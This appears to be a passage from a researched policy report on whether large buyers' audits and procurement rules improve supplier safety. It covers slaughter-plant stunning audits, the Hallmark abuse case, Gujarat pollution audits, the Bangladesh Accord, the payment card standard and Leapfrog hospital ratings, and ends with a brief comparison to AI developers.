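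Given this evidence, the audits probably caused a substantial part of the improvement, but we can't tell how much. The repairs were cheap and Grandin had described them in 1997, but many plants made them only when a large customer began checking. Some of the improvement may have lasted only as long as the audit visit, since a plant that fears losing McDonald's as a customer has a strong reason to put its best worker on the gun that day.

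### A law that began as a purchasing rule

Congress passed the Humane Slaughter Act (*Public Law 85-765*, U.S. Congress, 1958) in August 1958, after widespread public concern about cruelty in meat-packing plants. The act made humane slaughter U.S. policy. It required workers to make an animal insensible with a single blow, shot or other "rapid and effective" method before hoisting or cutting it, with an exception for religious slaughter.

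The law was a procurement requirement. It barred federal agencies from buying meat from companies that used other methods, but it did not ban those methods. Each supplier had to sign a statement that it was eligible, and a false statement could lead to prosecution. The law did not require anyone to audit the supplier or count how often a stun worked.

The 1958 law barred a company from selling to the government if any of its plants, or any plant of an affiliated company, used an unapproved slaughter method. The Meat Institute describes the law more narrowly, as covering only livestock slaughtered for sale to the government. Under the actual text, a packer that sold beef to the army from one plant had to use approved methods at all of its plants, but packers that sold nothing to the government could ignore the law.

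The purchasing ban was due to start after 30 June 1960. The day before, another law let agencies keep buying until 30 August from packers that did not comply, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2017).

In 1978, after the federal government had used its buying power for almost twenty years, Congress extended the duty to every federally inspected slaughter plant, whether or not it sold to the government, and repealed the purchasing ban. The change took effect a year later, and plants that could show hardship had up to 18 months more.

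The restaurant audits were the second attempt to improve American slaughter through purchasing. In the first, the government asked suppliers for a signature, whereas McDonald's set a critical limit and sent someone to count.

### Enforcement after 1978

FSIS can impose a much stronger penalty than any restaurant can. A plant can't legally slaughter animals for sale unless federal inspectors are present, so the agency can close it by withdrawing them. For smaller problems, an inspector can tag a piece of equipment to stop the plant from using it until it's fixed.

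But the inspectors' main job is food safety. Raymond (2018), the former USDA under secretary responsible for FSIS, explains in *Westland/Hallmark* that its staff could not be in the animal pens all day. In fiscal year 2002, inspectors checked humane handling 70,403 times, which GAO calculated was less than twice a week per plant. FSIS estimated that this work took the equivalent of 63 full-time staff in 2003. It had recently employed about 7,600 inspectors across meat and poultry plants.

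The limits of this were visible in 1996, about 17 years after the 1978 law took effect. At one plant, workers paralysed bulls with an electric prod in front of Grandin, even though they knew she was doing a survey for USDA.

GAO examined 553 violation records that inspectors wrote between January 2001 and March 2003, covering 272 of the 918 plants under the law. The records included 167 cases of ineffective stunning, and in 112 of those at least one conscious animal went on to slaughter. There were probably more cases, because FSIS could not find at least 44 other records and some inspectors did not know what they had to record.

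How FSIS responded depended on who was in charge:

- Inspectors stopped the stunning in more than half of the cases that involved one animal, but in less than half of those that involved several.
- One inspector saw six conscious animals slaughtered in five minutes and took no enforcement action.
- One plant received 16 violation records for bad stunning, and the district manager did not suspend it because the causes differed. Another manager told GAO that such a plant was a clear candidate for suspension.
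- FSIS suspended a different plant over a lack of water and a fence board that stuck out.

Part of the difficulty was that the law allows no missed shots. Grandin thinks this is impossible, and even the best of the audited plants sometimes missed. Inspectors therefore had to decide which violations deserved a response, with little guidance on how many were too many. The audits' 95% threshold was formally less strict than the law, but much easier to apply consistently.

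When GAO raised the idea of using Grandin's scoring, FSIS officials saw some value in it for monitoring but said it could not be a regulatory standard because the law requires every first stun to work.

Enforcement grew during the 2000s but remained uneven. Inspectors wrote 858 humane-handling records in about two years from January 2006, up from 553 in the slightly longer period GAO had studied. The increase could reflect better record keeping as well as stricter inspection. The USDA inspector general's *Evaluation of FSIS Management Controls Over Pre-Slaughter Activities* found that inspectors at one California plant wrote no such records between December 2004 and February 2008, although they knew of at least two incidents of abuse.

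FSIS temporarily closed 12 plants for inhumane handling in 2007, according to Raymond. It closed 22 in the first few months after an undercover video of the California plant came out in January 2008, so the agency could act quickly when it looked harder. But the inspectors GAO surveyed for a 2010 report still disagreed about how to respond to the same violation.

### How much faster, and where

The law may have achieved more than the stunning scores suggest. Its clearest requirement is that animals be insensible before workers hoist them, and plants almost always met it in 1996. They also had a safety reason to meet it, since a conscious animal on the rail can injure workers. Grandin's counts began long after the law took effect, so they can't be used to measure what the law had already changed.

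The audits were clearly faster than earlier enforcement at improving first-shot stunning. Plants missed an average of 10.5% of first shots after about 17 years under the 1978 law, and 3.8% in the first year of the audits. Even if part of the improvement came in 1997 and 1998, it took no more than three years. In a 2012 paper, Grandin credits both the audits and stricter inspectors for the later gains, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

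The buyers also had help from the government. In January 1997, Grandin's report on the USDA-funded survey recommended immediate action whenever a plant stunned fewer than 95% of its cattle with one shot. USDA therefore had the measure and the limit two years before McDonald's used them in its audits, which began in 1999. In March 1998, FSIS's survey report recommended that a working group consider measurable criteria, either voluntary or mandatory. But a USDA directive on numerical scoring was still recent when Meat+Poultry's *Room for improvement* discussed GAO's survey of inspectors, so the buyers were roughly a decade ahead of USDA's directive.

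The evidence is weaker for the other measures. The 1996 average for vocalising comes from only six plants, and without the worst one it would have been about 3%, close to the 1999 figure. Falls were rarer in 2010 than in 1996, but federal enforcement also grew over those 14 years. Prod use fell after the first year of audits, but the 1996 survey scored too few beef plants to show whether it had fallen before then.

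This applies mainly to large and medium-sized beef plants. The chains and Grandin audited 66 beef plants between 1999 and 2002, while about 630 federally inspected plants slaughtered cattle in 2007. The audited plants handled far more than a tenth of the cattle because they were much larger. The law was often the only outside check on the hundreds of small plants that did not sell to the chains.

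## How do audited suppliers pass while behaving badly?

The restaurant chains' auditors usually watched about 100 animals on one day. At Hallmark Meat Packing, a slaughter plant in Chino, California, someone filmed on other days. Hallmark killed about 500 cattle a day, mostly old dairy cows, and a linked company, Westland, sold the beef. Its customers included the federal government, which bought 27 million pounds in a year for school lunches and other food programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abuse at meat plant is probed*.

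### Two good audits at Hallmark

Old dairy cows are often weak, and federal rules generally banned meat from cows that couldn't stand, so workers at Hallmark had a reason to get a collapsed cow back on its feet before an inspector saw it. In autumn 2007, an investigator from the Humane Society of the United States took a job at the plant and secretly filmed workers ramming cows with a forklift, shocking them and spraying high-pressure water into their nostrils.

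The investigator had been filming for about six weeks when, on 12 November, managers gathered the workers who handled cattle. The Humane Society's president told Philip Brasher, a reporter for the *Des Moines Register*, that the managers lectured the workers in Spanish for an hour on how to treat the animals. But the investigator told congressional staff that managers asked workers not to mistreat animals in front of the inspectors, according to *Severe gaps in USDA oversight of Westland/Hallmark plant* (2008), a memo from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both accounts come from the Humane Society's side.

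An auditor from HACCP Consulting Group arrived the next day for a two-day visit that his firm had arranged with Hallmark in advance. He was the firm's vice president and a former federal meat inspector, so inexperience probably doesn't explain what he missed. He reported that Hallmark had a well-designed humane-handling programme.

A week later, an auditor from another firm, Silliker, gave the plant 106 points out of 110 on a widely used humane-handling audit. The plant got perfect marks for the condition of its cattle, for unloading and for treatment in the pens. But USDA OIG, the agriculture department's inspector general, later analysed the videos and found that workers had abused cows in the unloading areas and the pens.

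The Humane Society released its video on 30 January 2008. Within hours, USDA suspended Westland from its food programmes. USDA's inspection agency, FSIS, suspended Hallmark on 4 February, three days after the plant voluntarily stopped work. USDA acted faster as a buyer than as a regulator, but in both roles it had to wait for the Humane Society's evidence.

On 17 February, the company recalled 143,383,823 pounds of beef, which was two years of production. It was the largest meat recall in US history at the time. The health risk was low, according to FSIS's *California Firm Recalls Beef Products Derived from Non-Ambulatory Cattle* (2008). The company recalled the beef because the plant had not always called the government veterinarian back when a cow collapsed after passing inspection. Courts convicted two former workers of animal cruelty. The company's president tried to put the Silliker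 report into evidence at the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing *Regulatory Failure*.

Government inspectors did no better than the private auditors, even though five of them worked at the plant and most of the abuse appears to have happened during their working hours. Three had to stay at their stations on the slaughter line. The other two, a veterinarian and a colleague, covered everything else, and the colleague estimated he spent half his time at the processing plant next door. The veterinarian checked live cattle at 6:30 a.m. and 12:30 p.m., so workers knew when to expect him. He said he had asked to make unannounced visits after hours, but that the agency refused because of possible liability.

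USDA also sent a specialist to review the plant in May 2007, and she found no violations. She saw workers use an electric prod on 9 of 100 cattle, down from 33 of 100 at the previous review in December 2005. The undercover investigator, who arrived a few months later, said workers used prods routinely in the chute. Handling may have worsened over the summer, or the workers may have behaved better in May because they were being watched.

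### Staged behaviour

Audit gaming means doing well on the audit but not the rest of the time. The simplest way is to behave well only while the auditor is there, which works best for things people can change in minutes. A worker can put down a prod when a visitor appears, and the investigator described one worker at Hallmark who hid his from an inspector. A plant can't replace a slippery floor that quickly, so an auditor can still learn something about the equipment from a staged visit.

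Grandin told Brasher that unannounced visits wouldn't necessarily help. Once an auditor comes through the gate, supervisors have plenty of time to warn the workers.

Audit data from consumer goods factories supports her. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands selling products such as clothes, electronics and toys. The average audit found 6.5 violations. Unannounced audits found only about 0.2 more than announced ones at the same factory, a difference small enough to be chance.

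An auditor can also miss abuse that nobody hides. Suppose workers mistreated one cow in every 200, which at Hallmark would have been two or three a day. An auditor who watched 100 cattle would see no abuse about 61% of the time. A sample of that size is large enough to detect common faults such as missed shots, but too small to reliably detect rare acts of cruelty.

### False paperwork

An auditor visits for one day, and the supplier writes the records that cover the rest of the year, so it can fake them. In her advice to meat buyers, Grandin says she has seen every method of creating fake paperwork in her 40-year career. She tells auditors to watch the animals first and look at the files second.

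Hallmark's records looked good in May 2007. Managers told the USDA reviewer that everyone who handled livestock had training at least once a month and signed an attendance sheet. When the investigator started work that autumn, his training was a handbook and about five minutes with a manager. Managers also said that staff checked the quality of stunning at random times throughout the day. The reviewer noticed that they had written down only the morning checks, but she recorded no violation.

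Inspectors sometimes let plant workers do their paperwork. The veterinarian at Hallmark had workers fill in the forms for cattle that looked ill. He also let them skip the metal ear tags that identified these animals, to save time. USDA OIG described the result as essentially an "honor system". If a worker let a sick cow into the main group, no tag would show that it needed another examination.

### Auditors who depend on the firm they check

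An auditor may also see a problem and leave it out of the report because the firm being audited is paying. People suspected this after food poisoning traced to the Peanut Corporation of America made nearly 700 people ill and was blamed for at least nine deaths. The company had hired its own inspectors, who failed to find long-standing sanitary problems, according to Restaurant Business' *Just how reliable are third party inspections*. One case can't show whether the inspectors were lenient or careless. Measuring how much the payment matters requires changing who pays and comparing the reports.

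*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied third-party pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential for pollution had needed a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and reported to the state regulator.

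The plant chose and paid its auditor. On paper, an auditor could lose its certification for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

The low prices of audits suggested that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. The plants that disclosed what they paid gave an average of 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000.

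Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, into a new system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
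- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the re-check from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided the result by the pollutant's standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, so they could average different pollutants on one scale. An auditor whose readings matched the re-checks exactly scored zero.

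Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered re-checks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum. Particulates are fine particles in the smoke from a plant's boiler.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
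| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, while re-checks showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. They even reported some very clean plants as barely passing, probably because making up a reading was cheaper than taking one.

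The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, at plants where the average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30.

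Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power or water in under 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when a reading was above ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly at plants whose readings were high enough to make a penalty likely.

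The pollution result is less certain than the result on false reports. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The difference also came almost entirely from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance.

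The experiment also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers, and if plants could still choose their auditor, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped.

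The researchers estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

A large buyer could copy most of this design by choosing the auditor, paying the fee and ordering the re-checks itself. It would also need a penalty that suppliers fear, such as delisting, because in Gujarat the threat of punishment came from the regulator.

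### What changes an auditor's report

Brands already pay for some audits of the factories they buy from, so Short and colleagues could compare those audits with ones that the supplier or its agent paid for. They looked at repeated audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories shouldn't distort the results.

| Difference between the audits | Effect on the number of violations reported |
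|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | About 0.35 more |
| The team has both men and women, instead of only men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The best-trained auditor has taken nine training courses, instead of two | About 1 more |

The effect of who pays for the audit is about 8% of the average, far less than the change in Gujarat, possibly because several things changed at once there. The factory auditors also worked for a large company that relied on buyers' trust, so it had more to lose from a false report than a small Gujarati firm selling cheap paperwork.

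Nobody re-checked these factories, so the reports that list more violations may not be more accurate. A strict auditor might write up trivial faults that a more experienced one would ignore. But it is hard to see why paying for an audit would make a factory safer, so leniency probably explains at least some of the difference.

Buyers could act on some of these findings cheaply by asking for well-trained auditors and a different team each time, but very few do. Managers at auditing firms told the researchers that they mostly assigned auditors by language, availability and minimum training. Several said that sending the same person back could make an audit quicker and cheaper.

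Auditors also reported fewer violations at each successive audit, at least up to the fourth, when they reported 2.8 fewer than at the first. Working conditions may have improved, or managers may have learned what auditors look for. In another paper based on thousands of audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when the auditors were highly trained and the programme signalled a cooperative approach.

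### Standards weakened by the firms they bind

An honest auditor who sees everything can still pass a bad supplier if the standard's critical limit is low enough. Firms that expect to be audited have a reason to join the committee that writes the standard. If they end up controlling it, this is called capture.

Grandin has sat on many such committees, and she writes that the worst producers joined them to weaken the standards. At a meeting of pork producers, she argued with a man who wanted farms to pass even if 10% of their sows were emaciated. She told him this was "a joke, not an audit", since a farm that bad would go out of business anyway. In 2014, another producer told her on a conference call that he saved money by crowding his pigs onto one fewer truck, even if a few more died.

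These producer groups set lenient limits so that poor performers could pass. By contrast, most of the beef plants Grandin had surveyed would have failed under her 1997 limits.

The industry had accepted those limits without expecting major buyers to adopt them, and once McDonald's did, it was too late to argue for looser ones. Other industries have seen what happened, so they may pay more attention when someone drafts a voluntary standard.

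This account comes only from Grandin, who took one side in the arguments she describes. The cattle limits also haven't steadily weakened since the restaurant audits, although the limit on falls is now looser.

### Cameras that an outsider watches

After Hallmark, Grandin called for cameras in the pens. Cameras make it harder to behave well only during an audit, because workers can't tell when someone is watching.

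Installing cameras is not enough, though. In *Cameras, auditing programs have helped humane handling* (Halladay, 2017), Grandin recalls that plants had installed them 20 years earlier but stopped looking at the footage once the novelty wore off. She thinks an outside company has to watch it. Arrowsight, one such company, reviews at least 20 minutes of every shift, chosen at random, and alerts both the plant's managers and their head office when it sees a problem. The meat packers Cargill and JBS introduced its service at their plants between about 2008 and 2010. According to Grandin, big companies were installing such systems because their customers demanded it.

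A 20-minute check covers only about 4% of an eight-hour shift, but repeated checks can catch regular abuse. Suppose workers mistreat cattle for one half-hour in every shift, and a reviewer watches one 20-minute block of each shift. The block would overlap with the abuse about 11% of the time. Over 20 shifts, the reviewer would have about a 90% chance of catching it at least once, as long as the camera covers the right place and the reviewer recognises what is happening.

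The published evidence that camera monitoring works is weak. Arrowsight's chief executive told Halladay that most clients had reached at least 95% compliance with their animal-handling guidelines, and that plants using the service produced about 57% of the beef in the US and Canada. But the company was describing its own product, the clients set the guidelines, and the article gives no scores from before the cameras were installed or from similar plants without them.

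FSIS told USDA OIG that camera footage might not show whether an animal was conscious at a particular moment, so cameras are probably better at catching rough handling than failed stunning.

Access to the footage can also be a problem. Three of the ten other plants that USDA OIG visited had cameras, but none gave government inspectors access, and managers at one said they would refuse if asked. FSIS replied that it had legal authority to see such records. A buyer can avoid this dispute by writing access into the contract.

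### Grandin's three-part system

Grandin recommends that buyers combine three kinds of audit, which she compares to the legs of a tripod:

- The plant audits itself. Its own staff are there every day and can find a worn stun gun long before an outsider visits.
- An independent firm audits the plant and also examines the plant's internal audits.
- Senior quality managers from the buyer audit a share of the suppliers themselves, to find out whether the independent auditors are doing their job.

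Buyers are most likely to skip the last of these, since they have already paid someone else to look. Grandin says a common cause of serious supply chain failures was that the buyer's head office made no such checks. Her evidence is her own experience, but similar checks were used in Gujarat, where re-checking one reading in five was part of a package that made auditors far more honest.

The details of each audit matter as much as having all three kinds. Soon after the Hallmark video came out, Grandin told The National Provisioner, a meat industry magazine, that such abuse does not happen at plants that large restaurant or retail customers regularly audit. Yet Hallmark's own staff audited its handling, two outside firms visited in November 2007, and USDA mentioned a customer audit in its May 2007 review.

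The customer's audits may have been too rare to count as regular. But if they were like the visit on 13 November, more of them might not have helped, because workers would have had time to prepare for each one.

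## Where else have large buyers changed safety, and where did they fail?

McDonald's may have succeeded with slaughter plants because of conditions specific to meat packing, such as cheap repairs or a customer that bought from nearly every large plant. Large buyers have also set rules for ground beef, clothing factories, card payments and hospitals, with mixed results.

### Ground beef for restaurants and schools

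Fast-food chains have had detailed safety standards for the raw ground meat they buy since the early 2000s, according to *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety*, an overview from USDA's Economic Research Service (Ollinger and Rhodes, 2017). In 2001, about 45% of meat processing plants and 66% of poultry plants had contracts stricter than the federal rules. The best evidence on such contracts comes from a government buyer, USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service (AMS), which buys ground beef for school lunches.

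AMS requires a Salmonella test for every 10,000 pounds and rejects any lot that tests positive. FSIS, the regulator, allows up to 5 of 53 samples to test positive and usually tests a plant less than once a year. A lot that AMS rejects can't go to any other USDA food programme, so the supplier has to sell it for less or throw it away. A supplier that keeps failing can lose the right to bid.

Ollinger, Guthrie and Bovay (2014), in *The Food Safety Performance of Ground Beef Suppliers to the National School Lunch Program*, compared test results from 2006 to 2012:

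| Ground beef | Share of samples with Salmonella |
|---|---|
| Sold to AMS for schools | 0.7% |
| Sold to other customers by plants that bid for school contracts | 1.6% |
| Sold to other customers by plants that AMS had approved but that did not bid | 4.1% |

The first two rows suggest that plants took more care with beef for schools. But the plants collected the school samples themselves and sent them to an outside laboratory, while FSIS tested the other beef. Some of the difference could therefore come from how the plants sampled.

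The third row probably reflects self-selection. Plants know their own test results before deciding whether to bid, and Ollinger and colleagues found some evidence that plants bid only when they were confident of passing. AMS therefore got cleaner beef partly by attracting cleaner plants. On the beef they sold elsewhere, the bidders did no better than plants that had never sought AMS approval. Approved suppliers of school chicken, however, also did modestly better on the chicken they sold to other customers.

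Some of the risk also moves to other people, because beef that fails the school test can go to other buyers and eventually reach consumers, according to Medical Xpress' *National school lunch program aces safety test* (2018). Food Safety News' *National school lunch program aces safety test* (2018) reports no signs of Salmonella or E. coli illness from school lunches between 2005 and 2014, while commercially sold ground beef caused 79 outbreaks. That comparison makes AMS look better than it should, because far more people eat commercial beef and about two-thirds of the ground beef in schools arrived already cooked.

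Ollinger and Rhodes cite a 2009 estimate that, across the wider industry, market signals accounted for about two-thirds of Salmonella control and regulation for about one-third. Market signals include the fear of recalls and bad publicity, so contracts must account for less than two-thirds.

The regulator also helped buyers be strict. FSIS wanted to update its chicken rules in 2003 but could not tighten the Salmonella limit, because contamination wasn't falling and a lower limit would have looked too costly. It began rating plants in 2006 and published the names of mediocre and poor performers from 2008, so buyers could see which plants to avoid. As contamination fell, FSIS was able to cut its limit from 21.5% to 9.8% in 2011. The share of chicken samples with Salmonella fell from about 14% in 2005 to 2% in 2014. About three-quarters of that fall coincided with the disclosure policy and the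 new limit, although buyers may also have tightened their standards for other reasons.

### Clothing factories in Bangladesh

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had checked two of the building's factories against a private labour standard. Each clothing brand ran its own audits, and a brand that dropped an unsafe factory would bear the cost alone while its competitors kept buying there.

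The Bangladesh Accord, which brands and trade unions signed that year, made the brands act together. More than 200 of them agreed to have engineers inspect their suppliers' factories, to publish the reports, to pay prices that made repairs affordable, and to stop buying from factories that refused to cooperate. A union could take a brand to binding arbitration and enforce the award in the brand's home country. A group of mostly North American companies set up a parallel programme, the Alliance, with weaker obligations. The two programmes covered about 63% of workers in Bangladesh's export garment factories, according to NYU Stern (2017).

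*Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry* (James, Miles and colleagues, 2018) reports that by October 2016 the Accord had issued warnings to 472 suppliers and brands had stopped buying from 41. Engineers had found nearly 120,000 faults and confirmed the repair of more than 60,000. Factories had fixed 73% of the electrical faults from the first inspections, 51% of the fire-safety faults and only 24% of the structural ones.

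The repairs were extensive but slow. About three years after the collapse, only 2 of 1,667 factories had finished every repair, according to NYU Stern's *Three years after Rana Plaza*. By October 2016, 1,388 factories were behind schedule. Unlike a slaughter plant that needed a new floor surface, a garment factory might need sprinklers or stronger columns. The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, estimated in 2016 that repairs would cost most factories between $120,000 and $320,000. Factory owners paid most of this and complained that brands were still pushing prices down.

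The RMG Sustainability Council, which now runs the inspections, published the latest figures in its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). By June 2026, the council's engineers had confirmed repairs for 81% of 156,325 faults at 1,773 factories. This figure can't be compared with earlier ones because the council changed its method in January 2026.

Factories outside the brands' programmes give a rough idea of what would have happened without them. A government-led programme, supported by the International Labour Organization, inspected 1,549 of these factories. By July 2021, 630 had closed and the 793 still active had made 48% of their repairs, Just Style reports. The Accord's average had reached 93% seven months earlier. But factories that sell to big foreign brands probably had more money for repairs, so the buyers' programmes probably don't explain the whole difference.

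James and colleagues argue that the real test of repairs is whether fires and collapses become less common, which takes years to establish because large disasters are rare.

The most rigorous evidence comes from the Alliance. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but the state rarely enforced it. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* reports an experiment with 29 buyers and 84 of their supplier factories. The buyers enforced the law at a randomly chosen half of the factories by providing a little training and monitoring them closely for six months.

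Compliance rose by 0.22 standard deviations and an index of physical safety by 0.16, both small improvements. In the 62 factories with clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by about 15%. Well-managed factories improved most, while badly managed ones didn't improve. Four to five months later, compliance was still higher, but the difference in safety was small enough to be due to chance. The Alliance paid for part of the study but had no right to block the results.

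Workers may have paid for some of the improvements through lower wages. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) compared garment workers with similar workers in other industries. Working conditions improved after the Rana Plaza collapse, but by 2016 women's wages were at least 20% lower than the comparison predicted. The study measures the combined effect of everything that changed after the collapse, including a higher minimum wage and less subcontracting, so the wage loss may have had little to do with the Accord.

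Unions used the Accord's arbitration clause against two brands, and one case ended in a $2.3 million settlement in January 2018. But Bangladesh's government and factory owners resented foreign companies acting as regulators. A factory owner sued because the Accord considered his factories unsafe even though a national body had approved them, and the country's Supreme Court ordered the Accord to end its operations there.

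In June 2020, the work passed to the RMG Sustainability Council, where factory owners hold a third of the board seats. One of them, who also leads a trade association, told The Financial Express (*Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*) that the board had decided inspectors could add no new findings after a factory's third inspection. This spares owners an endless list of repairs, but it could also leave a dangerous fault off the list because an inspector noticed it too late. It is the sort of rule one would expect if factory owners had captured the council.

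### The payment card standard

The closest case to software is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require any business that handles card data to follow it, and the council that writes the standard does not enforce it. The standard works like a procurement requirement because it reaches shops through their contracts with banks, although the card companies aren't buyers, since shops pay to accept cards. A shop that breaks the rule can be fined and eventually lose the ability to take cards.

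Most of the requirements are input measures, such as encrypting card data, restricting who can see it, keeping logs and testing systems. Large businesses have an outside assessor check these every year.

Verizon, which sells these assessments, also checks some businesses between their yearly ones. Reuters' *Majority of Global Merchants Fall Short on Card Data Security Compliance* reports that about four in five failed an early round of these checks. Full compliance then rose to 55.4% in 2016 and fell to 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. These numbers are low partly because a business fails if even one control has lapsed.

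Many businesses seem to have prepared for the assessment and then relaxed. Violino (2015) reports Verizon's finding that only 29% were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) describes a "fire and forget" approach, in which businesses install a control and don't check whether it keeps working. They found it hardest to keep up the required regular tests of their own security. Verizon sells advice on these problems, so it has a reason to make them sound serious.

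Hackers have also breached companies that had passed their security assessments. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops, passed its assessment in 2008, the same year hackers were stealing card data from its network. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, about two months before hackers began taking data on 40 million cards.

The standard may still prevent breaches. Verizon has found for several years that breached companies tend to comply less than average. But investigators examine a company much more closely after a breach than assessors do in a normal year, so they are more likely to find gaps. Companies that comply may also be more careful in other ways, and no one has randomly assigned companies to follow the standard to rule this out.

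The penalty was also less threatening in practice. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009 and put it back about two months later. Heartland handled payments for many shops, so cutting it off permanently would have disrupted them and reduced Visa's own business.

The card standard is private, but it hasn't changed quickly. Its council published version 4.0 in March 2022, the old version stayed valid until March 2024, and businesses had until 31 March 2025 to meet all the new requirements. A few American states, including Nevada, have written the standard into law, but elsewhere it is enforced mainly through contracts.

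### Employers and hospitals

In 2000, a group of large American employers founded the Leapfrog Group to make hospitals safer. The year before, the Institute of Medicine had estimated that medical errors killed at least 44,000 patients a year in American hospitals. Employers pay for much of the country's private health insurance, and the founders hoped to use that money to change how hospitals worked.

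Leapfrog first asked hospitals to have doctors order drugs through software that catches errors, staff intensive care units with specialists, and leave certain risky operations to hospitals with enough experience. It asked hospitals to report their progress in a voluntary survey and published the answers. Employers could then steer their staff towards better hospitals or pay those hospitals more.

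Hospitals were slow to adopt computer ordering for drugs. *Use of Electronic Health Records in U.S. Hospitals* (Jha et al., 2009) found that only 17% had fully introduced it. In 2009, Congress approved large payments to hospitals that adopted electronic records, including computer ordering, and its use then spread quickly. Leapfrog may have helped draw attention to computer ordering, but federal money probably did more to get it into hospitals.

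Leapfrog's early scores were also a poor guide to whether patients survived. *Association Between Hospital-Reported Leapfrog Safe Practices Scores and Inpatient Mortality* (Kernisan et al., 2009) compared death rates at 155 hospitals that had reported on a longer list of safe practices. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate was 1.97% in the lowest-scoring quarter of hospitals and 2.00% in the highest. The hospitals had scored themselves, and most of the questions were about policies and training. Overall death rates may also be too crude to show a fall in preventable errors, because most patients who die in hospital die of their illness.

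Leapfrog's test of hospitals' ordering software was more informative than a survey that asked only whether a hospital had the software. Hospitals entered dangerous orders for imaginary patients and recorded which ones the software caught. *Mixed Results in the Safety Performance of Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Metzger et al., 2010) covers 62 hospitals, all of which would have received full credit on such a survey. Their software missed nearly half of the orders that would have killed a patient.

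Since 2012, Leapfrog has also graded hospitals from A to F, partly on infections and other harm to patients. *Lives Lost, Lives Saved* (Austin and Derk, 2019) estimated that the risk of avoidable death was 92% higher at hospitals with a D or F than at those with an A. But Leapfrog commissioned the study, which counted deaths using some of the same measures that determine the grades, so a strong link was almost guaranteed.

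### Which conditions recur

Suppliers' sales to these buyers are mostly not public, so the table uses the nearest available evidence of the buyers' share.

| | School lunch beef | Bangladesh Accord | Payment cards | Leapfrog Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyers' share of sales** | Small: AMS had approved 54 of 887 plants | Large: about 63% of export garment workers, with the Alliance | Very large for shops that depend on cards | Usually small for any one hospital |
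| **Measurability** | High: a laboratory tests every lot | High for repairs, low for preventing disasters | Medium: assessors can check controls, but breaches may stay hidden | Low at first, better with simulated orders |
| **Cost of compliance** | Moderate, and suppliers can include it in their bids | High, especially for structural repairs | Moderate to high, and it recurs every year | High for software and specialist staff |
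| **Credibility of the penalty** | High: AMS rejects the lot | High: many brands leave together | Mixed: fines are credible, a permanent ban less so | Low: employees still need a nearby hospital |
| **Legal backing** | Federal limits and inspectors | Binding arbitration abroad, resistance in Bangladesh | Mostly contracts | None at first, federal payments for software from 2009 |

A large share of sales helped, but it wasn't enough. The card companies had more power over shops than McDonald's had over slaughter plants, and many shops still let their security lapse between assessments. AMS was a small customer but got clean beef because it could test each lot before accepting it. It couldn't improve the beef that the same plants sold to others, though. A buyer that wants a supplier's whole business to become safer probably needs a larger share of its sales or has to act with other buyers. This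 could matter for AI if no single customer is important to a developer.

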